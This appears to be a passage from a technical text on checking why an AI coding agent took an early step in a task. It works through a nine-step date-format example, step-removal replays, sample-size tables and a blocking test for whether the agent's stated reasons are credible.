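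Once a task is finished, an agent asked to explain an early step can read its own transcript, find the later step that used the result, and present that use as the early step's purpose. The answer may be correct about the link, but it doesn't show that the agent had the later step in mind at the time, because any careful reader of the transcript could have given the same answer.

### Rebuilding the links from the record

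The record of an agent's actions shows what each step read and wrote, whatever the agent says about it. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to change the date format in a sales report and confirm that the totals stay the same. The agent takes nine steps:

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run program, save output | format.py, sales.csv | before.txt |
| 2 search code for dates | format.py | search result |
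| 3 edit format.py | search result, format.py | format.py |
| 4 run tests | format.py, tests.py | first test result |
| 5 edit tests.py | first test result, tests.py | tests.py |
| 6 run tests again | format.py, tests.py | second test result |
| 7 run program, save output | format.py, sales.csv | after.txt |
| 8 compare outputs | before.txt, after.txt | comparison |
| 9 report to user | second test result, comparison | final message |

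If we treat each file or message as a fact, the forward pass used for plans also works here. The chain from step 1 is:

- (1 run program, before.txt, 8 compare outputs)
- (8 compare outputs, comparison, 9 report to user)
- (9 report to user, final message, goal)

The first link has a span of 6, and every other link between steps has a span of 3 or less. As with the badge, the puzzling step is the one that isn't used until much later.

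The agent doesn't need before.txt until step 8, but it has to save the file before step 3, because after that edit the program no longer produces the old dates. Links between file names don't show this order. If the agent had saved before.txt after the edit, step 8 would still read it, but the comparison would match the new output with itself and prove nothing. The record therefore has to distinguish versions of each file. A program can then determine that step 1 needs the old format.py and that step 3 replaces it, which is the same consumer–threat ordering that keeps the badge before the drive to the kitchen.

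Messages are harder to treat this way than files. A language model normally receives the whole transcript each time it chooses an action, so every earlier message is technically an input to every later step. This gives 36 possible links for nine steps and 19,900 for 200 steps. The table above lists only the messages that each step plausibly used, as judged by whoever prepared the record. A file can cause a milder version of the same problem if a command opens it but ignores its contents. The resulting link is as misleading as an unnecessary precondition in an action model.

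Other reasons for a step leave no link to later steps. An agent may check whether anyone else is editing format.py and continue because nobody is. No later step reads the result, but a different result would have made the agent stop. An agent may also save before.txt for a comparison and later decide to rely on the tests instead. No later step then uses the file, although saving it made sense at the time. Baier and colleagues list explaining such changes of plan as an open question. In this case, the reasoning the agent wrote at step 1 would be more useful than the links, if it was accurate.

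### Running the task without the early step

The links show that step 8 used the saved output, but not that the task needed it. The closest equivalent to the removal test is to replay the record without step 1. A program restores the original files and runs the other recorded commands. Step 8 then fails because before.txt doesn't exist.

The program also needs a way to decide whether the goal is still met. It has to check whether a successful comparison supports the final message, which reports that the totals are the same. Checking only that the dates have changed and the tests pass would make step 1 look unnecessary. Checking only the final message would too, because the replay reproduces the old text.

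A live agent can adapt during the removal test, so the test shows only whether the agent had another way to do the job, as forbidding an action and replanning does. For example, when the agent finds that before.txt is missing, it might restore the old code from a backup, run it, save the output and then complete the task.

The result also depends on what the experimenter removes. If the experimenter removes every trace of step 1 from the transcript, the agent may take a different route from the start. If the experimenter deletes the saved file but leaves the record of saving it in the transcript, the agent will probably continue much as before until step 8. This is close to the two-copy test for policies, with the transcript as the φ copy and the files as the original facts.

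Chance makes live reruns harder to interpret. A language model usually selects each token partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Suppose it succeeds in 80 per cent of runs with the early step and 60 per cent without it. If we run it once each way, the chance that only the run with the step succeeds is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 per cent. The chance that only the run without the step succeeds is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent, and in the remaining 56 per cent of cases both runs have the same result.

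More runs help, but the number needed to detect a difference grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. The table uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

| Success with the step | Success without it | Runs needed each way |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 |
| 80% | 60% | 82 |
| 80% | 75% | 1,094 |

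To test each of the nine steps for a 20-point difference, an experimenter would need 82 ordinary runs plus 82 runs for each removed step, or 820 in total. For a run of 200 steps, the total would be 16,482. Fixing the random numbers doesn't solve the problem, because removing a step changes the model's input, so its later choices can still differ from those in the ordinary run.

The experimenter can use less computation by restoring everything as it was just before step 8, deleting before.txt and letting the agent continue. Only the last two steps can then vary by chance. This shows whether the agent can finish without the file at that point, but not what the agent would have done if it had never saved the output.

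None of these reruns shows whether the agent took step 1 because it expected to make a comparison. To test that, the experimenter can use Hüyük and Doshi-Velez's method and block the later action, telling the agent at the start that it can't compare files and that the user will check the totals. If the agent saved the output in 90 per cent of ordinary runs but only 30 per cent of blocked runs, the strategic link score would be 0.6, and the agent's stated reason would be credible. If it still saved the output in 90 per cent of blocked runs, the score would be 0, and the agent might be saving the output out of habit or so that the user could make the comparison.
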